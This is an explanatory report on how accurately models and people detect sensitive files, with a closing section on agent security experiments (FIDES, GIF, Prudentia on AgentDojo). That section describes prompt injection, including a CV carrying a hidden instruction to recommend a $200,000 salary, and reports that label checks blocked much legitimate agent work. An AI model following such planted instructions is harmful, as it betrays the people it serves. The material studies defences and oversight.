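The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same answer. This can be misleading when most items are harmless, because two reviewers who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time whatever they flag. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each kept their own overall rate of flagging but chose the items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In this invented example, two reviewers read 100 files from each of two folders.

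| | Mostly harmless folder | Evenly mixed folder |
|---|---|---|
| Both say sensitive | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first says sensitive | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says sensitive | 4 | 4 |
| Both say harmless | 90 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the first folder, each reviewer flags 6% of the files. By chance, both would flag 0.36% of the files (0.06²) and both would pass 88.36% (0.94²), so they would agree on about 88.7%. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because the reviewers flagged ten files between them but both flagged only two of those.

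Fleiss's kappa uses the same formula for three or more reviewers. Observed agreement is the share of reviewer pairs who agree on an item, averaged across items, and chance agreement is calculated from how often the reviewers as a group gave each answer.

### Why agreement varies so much

Four studies of sensitive content report very different kappas.

| Material | What the reviewers judged | Reviewers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
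|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monsanto documents | Whether a sentence reveals a given kind of business information | 3 | 77% of pairs | 0.33 |
| REDACT | The sensitivity tier of an item of personal data | 2 | 90.5% | 0.25 |
| Pages related to RVL-CDIP | Whether a page contains listed types of personal data | 5 | Not reported | 0.918 |
| Security documents | Category and subcategory of a document | 2 | 98.5% | 0.984 |

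The Monsanto documents became public through lawsuits over the company's weedkiller, Roundup. A law firm had sorted them into four topics, including ghostwritten research and attempts to influence regulators. Neerbek gave three annotators a description of each topic, an introduction to the case and a practice session. The annotators then labelled 1,073 sentences and could read the sentences around each one. All three agreed on only 66% of the sentences, and any two of them agreed on 77% on average.

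The REDACT figure is harder to interpret. A kappa of 0.25 with 90.5% raw agreement implies chance agreement of about 87%. The two annotators checked 510 items, ten from each of 51 types, and nine of those types are in the highest tier. If they had chosen among the three tiers themselves, chance agreement should have been at most about 71%. They probably judged whether the tier already assigned to each item was correct, and nearly always said yes. In that case, the low kappa means they seldom objected to the same assignments. It doesn't show how much they would have differed if they had assigned the tiers themselves.

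The high agreement figures come from studies that asked more concrete questions. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, five annotators looked for listed types of data, such as dates of birth and home addresses, in two smaller collections from the same tobacco archive. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026), two reviewers chose from seven categories, such as medical, credentials and confidential, and 51 subcategories, and gave the same answer for 197 of 200 documents.

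Written definitions alone can't explain the difference, because the Monsanto and REDACT studies also used them. A more likely explanation is that reviewers agree when a definition refers to something visible on the page. They can point to a date of birth, but they have to judge whether a sentence reveals an attempt to influence a regulator. The studies also differ in other ways. The Monsanto annotators judged single sentences, while the reviewers with high agreement judged whole pages or documents. Half of the 200 security documents came from a generated benchmark, and a document written to fit a category is probably easier to classify than an ordinary email.

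The high figures also provide little evidence about business secrets. The RVL-CDIP annotators looked only for personal data. Half of the sample that Dobrovolskyi's reviewers judged came from a generated set in which a tenth of the documents were confidential, and the other half came from a set of real documents with no confidential category. If the sample followed these proportions, it contained only about ten confidential documents.

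In Fu and colleagues' workplace scenarios, people agreed with 82.5–95.0% of the labels for which information a task needed and which the agent should withhold. But a language model had written the entries and then revised any whose intended label it could not reproduce. This would have removed many of the borderline cases on which people disagree.

### How well models find confidential content

Models do much better on some kinds of sensitive documents than on others. The table gives one result from each of four tests.

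| Material | Who supplied the labels | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 generated confidential documents, among 1,000 | The benchmark's author | Fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 diplomatic cables | Government officials | BERT | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 4,502 sentences from White House documents | Researchers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 1,702 Enron emails with personal content marked | Human annotators | T5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

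In a benchmark of generated documents, Dobrovolskyi's fine-tuned model and GPT-5 both found all 100 confidential documents, Claude Sonnet 4 found 99, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 85 and Claude Opus 4 found 61. A set of 48 pattern rules found none. The fine-tuned model wrongly flagged 2% of the safe documents, compared with 22–63% for the commercial models. But Dobrovolskyi created both the training data and the benchmark, and the commercial models were given no examples of how he classifies documents. The benchmark also includes military orders and texts marked "TOP SECRET", which are probably easier to recognise than a consulting firm's merger plan.

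On 200 documents, half of them from public datasets, the fine-tuned model disagreed with the benchmark's labels 25 times. The two reviewers decided that the label was wrong in 15 of these cases and the model in ten. Yet Dobrovolskyi excluded five ambiguous documents and reports an accuracy of 90.8% on the other 195, which implies about 18 errors rather than ten, possibly because some corrected labels turned apparent successes into errors. The model chose the right subcategory for only 48% of the generated documents, although the reviewers almost always agreed on one.

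Labels from real work can make a detector look more accurate than it is if traces of them remain in the text. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, each with an official classification. Many cables contained traces of that classification, such as "(S)" for secret at the start of a paragraph. A simple word-based classifier was 99.0% accurate with these markings and 86.3% accurate without them. The best model, BERT, reached 89.1% on the cleaned text. It missed about 13% of the restricted cables and wrongly flagged about 8% of the others.

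The consulting firm could easily make the same mistake. If it trained a detector on already labelled files, many of them might have "Confidential" in the footer. The detector could learn to look for that word and do very well in a test on similar files. It would then fail on unlabelled files, which are the ones the firm needs it for.

**Internal deliberations.** Larooij and Graus tested language models on sentences from the Clinton White House, 29% of which researchers had labelled as deliberative. Without examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 81% of these, and Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an organisation's own computers, found 46%. That rose to 80% when Qwen's instructions set out the two legal tests as steps and included five examples that it tended to get wrong. It would then also raise about 68 false alarms for every 80 deliberative sentences it found.

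Spelling out the tests did not help every model. Gemini's recall fell from 81% to 78% and its precision from 55% to 51%. Adding a second model to criticise Qwen's answers, and a third to settle disputes, reduced Qwen's recall to 46–48%, because the criticism too often led Qwen to drop correct detections.

The deliberative sentences that every version of the method correctly identified often contained words such as "should", "could" and "I think". But some recommendations contain none of these words. For example, one deliberative sentence was an instruction to give a health agency the main authority and set up a referral process.

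*A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2026) reports a better result for Enron emails than the one in the table. A T5 model trained on 100,000 emails had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.76, while three general-purpose language models had precisions of only 0.16–0.25. But people had labelled just 1,702 emails and an earlier T5 model had labelled the rest, so the test largely measures how well the new T5 model reproduces the earlier one's labels. The figures in the table come from testing the earlier model against the human labels.

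These labels mark personal content, not business secrets. In one email that counts as non-sensitive, an employee asks whether Enron is trading through brokers without signed agreements, which Enron's lawyers might well have wanted to keep confidential. An email in which an executive forwards an acquaintance's résumé and wishes him luck counts as sensitive. McKechnie and colleagues describe it as a difficult case because it is both personal and professional.

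None of these tests includes a leading model from late 2026, and newer models may interpret such documents better.

### Giving the model the organisation's rules

Telkamp and Hulsebos tested whether written rules help a model judge data whose sensitivity depends on local circumstances. They worked with humanitarian data experts from the United Nations, whose information-sharing protocols state what aid organisations may publish in each country. For each table, their system found the protocol for the relevant country, or used a general one if there was none. The language model received the column headings, five rows and the rules, and had to cite the rule behind its decision.

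The test had 23 tables, nine of which contained sensitive data. With the rules, GPT-4o-mini's precision rose from 0.47 to 0.69, and the model still found all nine. The table below converts the reported scores for all five models into numbers of tables.

| Model | Found without rules | False alarms without rules | Found with rules | False alarms with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
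| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 9 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

GPT-4o-mini improved only by raising six fewer false alarms. Four of the five models raised fewer false alarms with the rules, but Qwen3 8B also missed two sensitive tables, and Gemma 3 12B did slightly worse. The scores imply that there were 24 tables, not 23, which makes little difference to the result.

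Finding all nine sensitive tables is also weak evidence of perfect recall, because a detector that finds 80% of such tables in the long run would find all nine about 13% of the time. Telkamp and Hulsebos created these nine tables with the experts' help, while the others were real, so a model might have relied on differences between the two groups that had nothing to do with the rules.

The approach is still promising for the consulting firm, which could give a detector each client's confidentiality agreement. Two humanitarian experts found the explanations accurate and useful for their own reviews. When the model cites a rule, a reviewer can also see whether the model misread the document or the rule was unclear.

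### What accuracy means when reviewers disagree

When reviewers disagree, a detector's score depends on whose answers count as correct. In the mostly harmless folder, each reviewer flagged six files, but only two files were on both lists. A detector that copied the second reviewer exactly would have a recall of 33% if the first reviewer's answers were the reference labels, and 100% if the second reviewer's were. Its accuracy would be at least 92% either way.

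A majority vote gives one answer per item but doesn't show how close the vote was. In the Monsanto study, one of the three annotators disagreed with the other two on 34% of the sentences. The average annotator therefore disagreed with the majority on about 11%, an accuracy of 89%. Neerbek's best keyword methods and his main neural network averaged 82% and 81% against the same kind of labels. This comparison favours the annotators, because their own votes helped form the majority.

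Even those scores may overstate how well the detectors worked. On three of the four topics, the best keyword method and both kinds of neural network had exactly the same accuracy (91.04% on influencing regulators, for example). This would happen if they all labeled every sentence harmless, in which case their recall would be zero.

The consulting firm could avoid some of this confusion by having at least two people review each test file and dividing the files into three groups. It can meaningfully measure recall on the files that every reviewer calls sensitive, and the false positive rate on the files that every reviewer calls harmless. For files on which the reviewers disagree, the firm can't call the detector's answer right or wrong until it decides what its rule means.

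Someone with the authority to interpret the rule should make that decision. McDonald and colleagues write that in lawsuits, junior staff usually check whether documents are relevant, but a senior lawyer typically decides which are privileged. The partner in charge of a client could do the same for disputed files and add each decision to the written rules as an example. Until the partner decides, the firm could block the agent from those files or have it ask for permission.

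## Calculating how detection errors affect an agent's limits

To set limits, the consulting firm needs to know what its detector's recall and false positive rate mean for an agent that reads dozens of files in one task. In this section's illustrative example, the firm has one million files, and 4% of them are sensitive, the same share as in the tobacco archive. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and at first it can scan every file.

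### One million files

Write N for the number of files, π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate.

| Quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files | N × π | 40,000 |
| Sensitive files found | N × π × r | 36,000 |
| Sensitive files missed | N × π × (1 − r) | 4,000 |
| Harmless files wrongly flagged | N × (1 − π) × f | 19,200 |
| Harmless files passed | N × (1 − π) × (1 − f) | 940,800 |
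| Precision | found ÷ (found + wrongly flagged) | 65% |
| Sensitive share of "clean" files | missed ÷ (missed + harmless passed) | 0.42% |

The "clean" files are the 944,800 that the detector scanned and did not flag. If an agent is limited to them, one in every 236 files it can access is sensitive, compared with one in 25 without the detector.

### What one task encounters

Suppose an agent reads n "clean" files chosen at random, and write e for the share of them that are sensitive. The chance that it reads at least one missed sensitive file is:

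1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.42%, the chance that a task involves at least one sensitive file is 4% for 10 files, 19% for 50 and 57% for 200. A firm that runs a hundred 50-file tasks a day should expect about 19 of them to involve a sensitive file. The detector would need a recall of about 99.5% to reduce the chance for a 50-file task to 1%.

False alarms follow the same formula. If a task needs 50 harmless files, the chance that the detector has wrongly flagged at least one of them is:

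1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

The effect of these errors depends on how the firm enforces its limit. If it blocks flagged files, the agent loses access to one of the 50 files on average and can work normally with the rest. If it lets the agent read them under the strictest-label rule, 64% of these tasks produce a wrongly restricted draft. Reducing that share to 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

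A false alarm near the end of a task does less damage than one at the start. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measure the cost of the rule as the share of tool calls that introduce a high-sensitivity label or run under one. If each of the 50 files takes one tool call, the average share in this example is 38%, although none of the files is sensitive:

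1 − (0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁵⁰) ÷ 50 = 38%

### Files that nobody has scanned

Now suppose the detector can scan only 60% of the sensitive files, because the rest are in unsupported formats or still waiting in the backlog. Its recall over all the firm's files is then:

coverage × recall on scanned files = 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%

The detector finds 21,600 of the 40,000 sensitive files. It misses 2,400 that it scanned and never examines another 16,000. If it scans the same share of harmless files, 60%, it leaves 400,000 files unscanned in total, and the firm has to decide what the agent may do with them.

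It could allow them all, forbid them all, or require the agent to ask a person for approval. To compare the three options, suppose that each sensitive file the agent wrongly reads costs the firm $990 on average, each harmless file it wrongly refuses costs $10, and each approval costs $5 in someone's time. The table shows the expected results for a task that requests 50 files at random from the whole million, assuming the person approving makes no mistakes.

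| Unscanned files are | Sensitive files read | Harmless files refused | Approvals | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0 | $917 |
| Forbidden | 0.12 | 19.8 | 0 | $317 |
| Subject to approval | 0.12 | 0.6 | 20 | $225 |

The first row is calculated from the 18,400 sensitive files that the agent could read (50 × 18,400 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.92). Forbidding unscanned files removes most of this risk, but it blocks 384,000 harmless files in addition to the 11,520 that the detector wrongly flags. Together these are 41% of the firm's harmless files, and an agent that can't use them may be of little use.

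The unscanned files include 24 harmless files for every sensitive one, so forbidding the agent to read them is cheaper than allowing it only if wrongly reading a sensitive file costs more than 24 times as much as wrongly refusing a harmless one. Requiring a careful reviewer's approval for each file is cheaper than forbidding access if each decision costs less than $9.60.

However, the cost of approval depends heavily on how careful the reviewer is. If the reviewer wrongly approves one sensitive file in ten, the cost rises to about $304 per task, almost as much as forbidding the files. A reviewer who faces 20 requests per task may start approving everything without reading it. Approval would then cost about $1,017 per task, more than allowing the files without review. The firm can reduce the number of requests by recording each decision as a label, so that nobody has to review the same unchanged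 file twice.

Microsoft offers similar choices for ordinary users' devices. Its *Help protect files that Endpoint Data Loss Prevention fails to scan* describes a preview feature that lets an administrator choose to audit, block, or "block with override" when someone tries to print a file that the software failed to scan, upload it to a restricted service, or copy it to a USB device or network share. An override is weaker than the approval in the table if the person who wants to copy the file can also lift the block. When an agent triggers the block, someone other than the agent should decide whether to lift it.

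A scan can also fail partway through. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced that its email service would be able to distinguish messages it could not scan from those it scanned only in part, for example when some classifiers failed. A partial scan might rule out card numbers in a file without checking for account numbers. Detection of timeouts and similar classification failures is off by default, and Microsoft's example rules only audit the affected messages. Unless an administrator turns this detection on and chooses a stricter action, the policy therefore treats an unfinished scan much like a clean one.

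### When errors cluster

The 19% and 64% figures assume that errors are independent, but a detector that fails on one page layout will probably fail on every document with that layout. Repeated layouts can be common. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports that 35.2% of the pages in that collection's test set had a duplicate or near-duplicate in its training set.

Suppose all 4,000 missed files are copies of one staff form, each filled in for a different person. The detector's recall is still 90%, but the risk to a task is very different. The table compares 1,000 tasks that each read 50 "clean" files. In the second row, each task reads either only copies of the form or none.

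| Misses | Tasks that expose sensitive files | Sensitive files per affected task | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 191 | Usually 1 | About 212 |
| All on one form | About 4 | 50 | About 212 |

Clustering makes an exposure rarer but much larger. It also makes the risk depend on the task. An agent that drafts a press release may never open the form, while one that summarises staff records could read hundreds.

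False alarms can cluster in the same way. If all 19,200 wrongly flagged files are one supplier's invoices, an agent that checks those invoices will be blocked every time, while most other tasks will run without a false alarm. The 64% chance of wrongful restriction would not apply to either group of tasks.

Agents also don't choose files at random. They search for the files most relevant to a task, and some tasks concern sensitive subjects. The sensitive share of "clean" files rises with prevalence:

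e = π(1 − r) ÷ [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

An agent that compares job candidates will mostly open résumés. In the tobacco archive, 43.6% of sampled résumés contained a date of birth. At that prevalence, with the same recall and false positive rate, 7.3% of the résumés marked clean would be sensitive, instead of 0.42%. An agent that read 50 of them would have a 98% chance of reading at least one sensitive résumé, even if the errors were independent.

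The firm should therefore calculate the risk for each kind of task, using the prevalence and error rates of the files that task is likely to open. An average over all one million files can make a recruitment agent look much safer than it is.

### Choosing the flagging threshold

Many detectors give each file a score, and the firm sets the threshold for flagging it. The best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost.

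Suppose a file has probability p of being sensitive. If the firm lets it through, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. If the firm flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is at least as cheap when:

(1 − p) × C_false ≤ p × C_miss

p ≥ C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $990, the threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 990), or 1%. The firm should therefore flag a file even if it is 98% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

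Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Suppose an exposed file does $1,000 of harm, and refusing a file costs $10 in lost work, whether or not it is sensitive. A miss then costs $990 more than a correct refusal, and the calculation should use that difference rather than the full $1,000.

The option of asking a person changes the rule again. In 1970 Chow described a classifier that decides clear cases and refers the uncertain ones. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for the case where both kinds of error cost the same, so that the two cut-offs are symmetrical. With the firm's unequal costs and a $5 approval by a reliable reviewer, they are:

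- below 0.5% (5 ÷ 990), allow the file, because the expected cost of a miss is less than $5;
- above 50% (1 − 5 ÷ 10), refuse it, because the expected cost of a false alarm is less than $5;
- in between, ask a person.

An unscanned file has a 4% chance of being sensitive, which puts it in the middle range. This is why approval was the cheapest treatment in the earlier comparison. According to the 2020 paper, applying the rule requires knowing only which side of each cut-off a file's probability falls on, not the exact probability.

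Even that can be hard to determine. Microsoft's confidence levels of 65, 75 and 85 are not probabilities, so the firm can't compare them with a 1% threshold. A detector's scores may also be based on a collection with a different prevalence. If within each group, sensitive and harmless, the firm's files resemble those in that collection, it can correct for this by rescaling the odds:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

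For example, suppose a detector was trained on a collection in which half the files were sensitive, and it gives a new file a 90% probability of being sensitive, or odds of 9 to 1. If 4% of the files it now scans are sensitive, the odds become 9 × (0.04 ÷ 0.96) = 0.375, which is a probability of 27%.

A more practical method is to try several settings on files that people have already judged and choose the one with the lowest total cost. Suppose a more sensitive setting raises recall from 90% to 97% and the false positive rate from 2% to 8%. If the agent requested each of the million files once, the costs would be:

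| Setting | Missed files | False alarms | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, false positive rate 2% | 4,000 | 19,200 | 65% | $4.15 million |
| Recall 97%, false positive rate 8% | 1,200 | 76,800 | 34% | $1.96 million |

The second setting costs less than half as much, although two-thirds of the files it flags are harmless. These costs apply if the firm blocks flagged files one at a time. Under the strictest-label rule, a task that reads 50 harmless files would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm at the second setting. The first false alarm could restrict the whole draft and cost far more than $10, so the firm would have to compare the settings by cost per task.

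### Measuring the miss rate on known sensitive files

The firm can't take its recall figure from a vendor or a benchmark, and it shouldn't rely on impressions either. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they were actually finding about 20%.

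The most direct test is to collect files known to be sensitive and count how many the detector misses. If the true miss rate is m and the files are a random sample of all sensitive files, the chance of no misses among n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A detector with a miss rate of 1% or more would therefore pass such a test less than 5% of the time. If the firm finds no misses in 300 files, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The shortcut for this calculation is called the rule of three:

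upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

One miss among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. The detector in the example would miss about 30 of the 300, which would put its recall between roughly 87% and 93%.

Finding the 300 sensitive files takes the most work. At 4% prevalence, people would have to read about 7,500 randomly chosen files (300 ÷ 0.04), which would take 250 hours at two minutes each. The same sample would include about 7,200 harmless files, enough to measure the false positive rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

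The firm can't use the detector to find the 300 files, because the sample would then leave out the files the detector misses. It could use files that employees have already labelled Confidential, but these may be easier for the detector to recognise than unlabelled ones.

A random sample can also leave out a rare kind of file. If one form accounts for 0.5% of the sensitive files, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no copy of it. The firm should therefore use stratified sampling, drawing a separate sample from each of the file types its agents use most.

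### Sampling the unflagged files

Lawyers face a similar problem when they use software to sort millions of documents and must hand over all the ones relevant to a case. A common check is to have people read a random sample of the documents the software marked irrelevant. The share that turn out to be relevant is called elusion. In the consulting firm example, elusion is the share of "clean" files that are sensitive, which is 0.42%.

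Ahmadia and colleagues warn that low elusion does not imply high recall, because the two have different denominators. In the example, 99.58% of the "clean" files are harmless, but the detector still misses 10% of the sensitive ones. To get recall from elusion, the firm also needs the number of sensitive files that the detector found:

missed files = elusion × number of "clean" files

recall = found ÷ (found + missed)

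Suppose reviewers read 300 random files that the detector marked clean and find nothing sensitive. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that elusion, the share of these files that are actually sensitive, is below 1%. But 1% of 944,800 files is about 9,400, so recall could still be as low as 79%. The firm's detector misses 4,000 files, yet a sample of 300 would contain none of them 28% of the time.

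Larger samples narrow the range for recall slowly, because misses are rare. In 3,000 "clean" files, reviewers would find about 13 sensitive ones. This would put recall between about 84% and 94%, assuming the firm knows how many flagged files are truly sensitive. Ahmadia and colleagues give a similar example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. Reviewers read 1,500 of the documents set aside and find ten relevant ones. Elusion is only 0.67%, but recall is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 10,000 as exact, although that number is also estimated from a sample.

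The firm also has to sample the flagged files to learn how many are truly sensitive. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association for legal discovery specialists, warns that reviewing only the documents set aside can overestimate recall. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend one random sample from the whole collection for most cases, because it measures precision, elusion and recall together.

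The consulting firm should base its sample size on the result it needs. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* lists four inputs: the number of relevant documents found, the number left out, the lowest acceptable recall and the expected elusion. For a recall of at least 80%, the firm can miss up to 9,000 files, which is an elusion of 0.95%. A sample of about 315 files with no misses would be enough to show that elusion is within this limit. But at the true elusion of 0.42%, a sample of that size would contain at least one miss about 74% of the time, so the firm should plan for a larger one.

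These calculations all assume that the reviewers are right, but Ahmadia and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. If the firm's reviewers recognise every sensitive file that the detector found but only half of those it missed, the measured recall will be 95% (36,000 ÷ 38,000) instead of 90%. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers judge the sample without knowing the software's answers. The reviewers can then recheck the disagreements and record every answer they change.

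### Testing again after a change

A measured miss rate applies to one version of a detector and one collection of files. Ahmadia and colleagues advise considering a new test when a language model or its instructions change, or when the collection changes substantially.

Some of these changes happen without any action by the firm, as with Microsoft's stricter distance rules. Google Cloud's *Sensitive Data Protection release notes* (2026) describe such a change to its detector for medical identifiers. From 11 May, the "latest" version of the detector also labelled medical record numbers as medical identifiers. By 13 July, the change also applied to customers who used the "stable" version or had not chosen a version, although they could keep the old behaviour for 90 days. A firm that read the May notice could have run both versions on its test files before the default changed.

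A change elsewhere in the process can matter as much as a new detector. Larson and Leach found that switching text recognition software alone changed the accuracy of document classifiers by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. Those classifiers sorted documents into categories such as letters and invoices, so the effect on sensitive-data detection could be larger or smaller. McDonald and colleagues note that new laws can also change which files count as sensitive. People then have to update the reference labels before the firm can use them for testing.

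The firm needs two sets of files for this, one fixed and one freshly sampled. The fixed set shows exactly which files a new version of the detector starts to catch or miss, so even a small set can reveal that it has stopped recognising a particular form. But a fixed set gradually becomes a poor guide to recall, because people adjust the detector until it does well on those files and the set never includes new kinds of document. The firm should therefore draw a fresh random sample each time it estimates recall for its risk calculations.

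## Experiments with agents that rely on detectors or labels

The risk calculations for the consulting firm assumed a detector with known error rates. Experiments with working agents can show whether limits based on labels work in practice, but most start from labels that are correct by design, so they test only what happens after labelling. Only one of those described here runs a detector that makes mistakes and counts what it misses.

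### How FIDES blocks an action

FIDES, a Microsoft agent by Costa and colleagues, attaches two kinds of label to data. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it came from a trusted source. FIDES tracks the source because of prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page to take control of an agent that reads it.

Suppose the consulting firm's agent has to write a project summary and email it to Dev, a subcontractor.

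1. **Label.** The agent opens a contract that Ana, Ben and Chloe may read. A small program wrapped around the file tool attaches this list to the text. It can also label parts of a result separately, such as the subject and body of an email.
2. **Hide.** The contract's label is stricter than that of the agent's working context, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
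3. **Combine.** The model asks to see the contract, and then a schedule that Ben, Chloe and Dev may read. Under the strictest-label rule, only Ben and Chloe may now read what the model writes.
4. **Check.** The model proposes an email to Dev. Before the email tool runs, a policy engine checks whether every recipient is a permitted reader of the text.
5. **Block.** Dev is not, so the tool does not run. The agent receives a notice and can try something else, such as sending the summary to Ben.

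If the model had left the contract in its variable, it could have written the summary from the schedule and sent it to Dev.

FIDES controls where data goes, but not what people can infer from the agent's actions. If the agent emails the firm's lawyers only when a contract contains a penalty clause, anyone who notices the email learns something about the contract.

### Where the labels come from

FIDES can only be as reliable as its labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts labels as part of the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the system to be secure.

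Costa and colleagues assume that data already has labels or that software can infer them. For example, they treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. They acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely, in which case the agent would refuse to send it to someone who already has it. The inferred label could also permit too many readers. If an employee once sent a client's price limit to the wrong address, the label would include that address.

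They also consider letting a detector change a label. For example, a system might label a document untrusted, then relabel it trusted if a classifier finds no hidden instructions. They warn that relying on probabilistic detectors and language models in this way could "overly dilute security guarantees".

Their own test avoided the problem because no attack could arrive in a field labelled trusted. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software, and marked a type of field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. For example, if one attack hid instructions in the body of an email, they treated every email body as untrusted. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent, while none succeeded against any of the agents with the checks. This is good evidence that the enforcement works when the labels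 are right, but the test didn't measure what happens when they are wrong.

### When nearly everything becomes restricted

Even when every label is correct, the strictest-label rule can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Costa and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed.

| Tasks | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
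|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding restricted data in variables recovered part of the loss in three of the four areas. In travel, the checks allowed most of the necessary actions anyway, and FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Some of the lost tasks were ones the checks should block, such as reading a file and making the bank transfers requested in it.

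These losses come mainly from trust labels. In this test, FIDES hid data only if it was less trusted than the context, never because it was more confidential. The results show how quickly restrictions can accumulate, but the firm can't use these results to predict the losses from a rule about confidential files.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls the same problem "taint explosion". It proposes measuring how much each passage of the input influences the output, instead of assuming that every passage does. The method makes tiny changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model, then estimates how much the probabilities of the next word change. If they hardly change, the passage had little influence on that word.

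In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The method attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text. A computer-checked proof shows that the exact measure does not understate the influence of sufficiently small changes, but it doesn't cover large changes, such as replacing one client's contract with another's.

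The method worked less well for private data than for hidden instructions. Štorek and colleagues measured how well it separated runs that broke a rule from runs that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over six models, it scored 0.75–0.91 on hidden instructions in AgentDojo and 0.64–0.75 on private data in web-browsing tasks, depending on how many of the most influential words they examined. An older method based on the model's attention scored 0.54–0.57 on the private data.

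This method could reduce unnecessary restrictions, but it doesn't find sensitive data. It needs labels showing which words are private. Štorek and colleagues assign these with simple rules, as earlier systems did, and leave better labelling to future work. Their tests used the benchmarks' own annotations as the correct answers, so they don't measure detector error. If a detector missed a client's price limit, the method might show that the limit strongly influenced an email, but no rule would apply to the limit.

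### Counting human approvals

Instead of stopping at a blocked action, an agent can ask a person to approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes two measures of how much human work this creates:

approval load = total approvals needed in the tasks that the agent completes

completion rate at k = tasks completed with at most k approvals each ÷ all tasks

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks. It completes the first with no approvals, completes the second with two, and fails the third after five requests. Its approval load is 2, its completion rate at 0 is one third, and its completion rate at 2 is two thirds.

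The study compared four agents on AgentDojo. The baseline has no labels, so a person approves every consequential action, such as sending a message. The other three ask only when an action fails a label check. One of them, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but also tells the model what the labels and rules are, so that it can plan around them. These are the results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Completed without approval | Completed with any number of approvals | Approval load |
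|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Labels alone cut approvals by about a fifth, and planning around them cut approvals much further. Part of the reduction comes from asking a person to trust a piece of data once instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, Prudentia can ask whether the email is trustworthy and, if the person says yes, do all ten. The researchers deliberately left out a similar option for confidential data because whether it is acceptable to share a secret depends on the recipient and the situation, so a person must approve each message that breaks the confidentiality rule.

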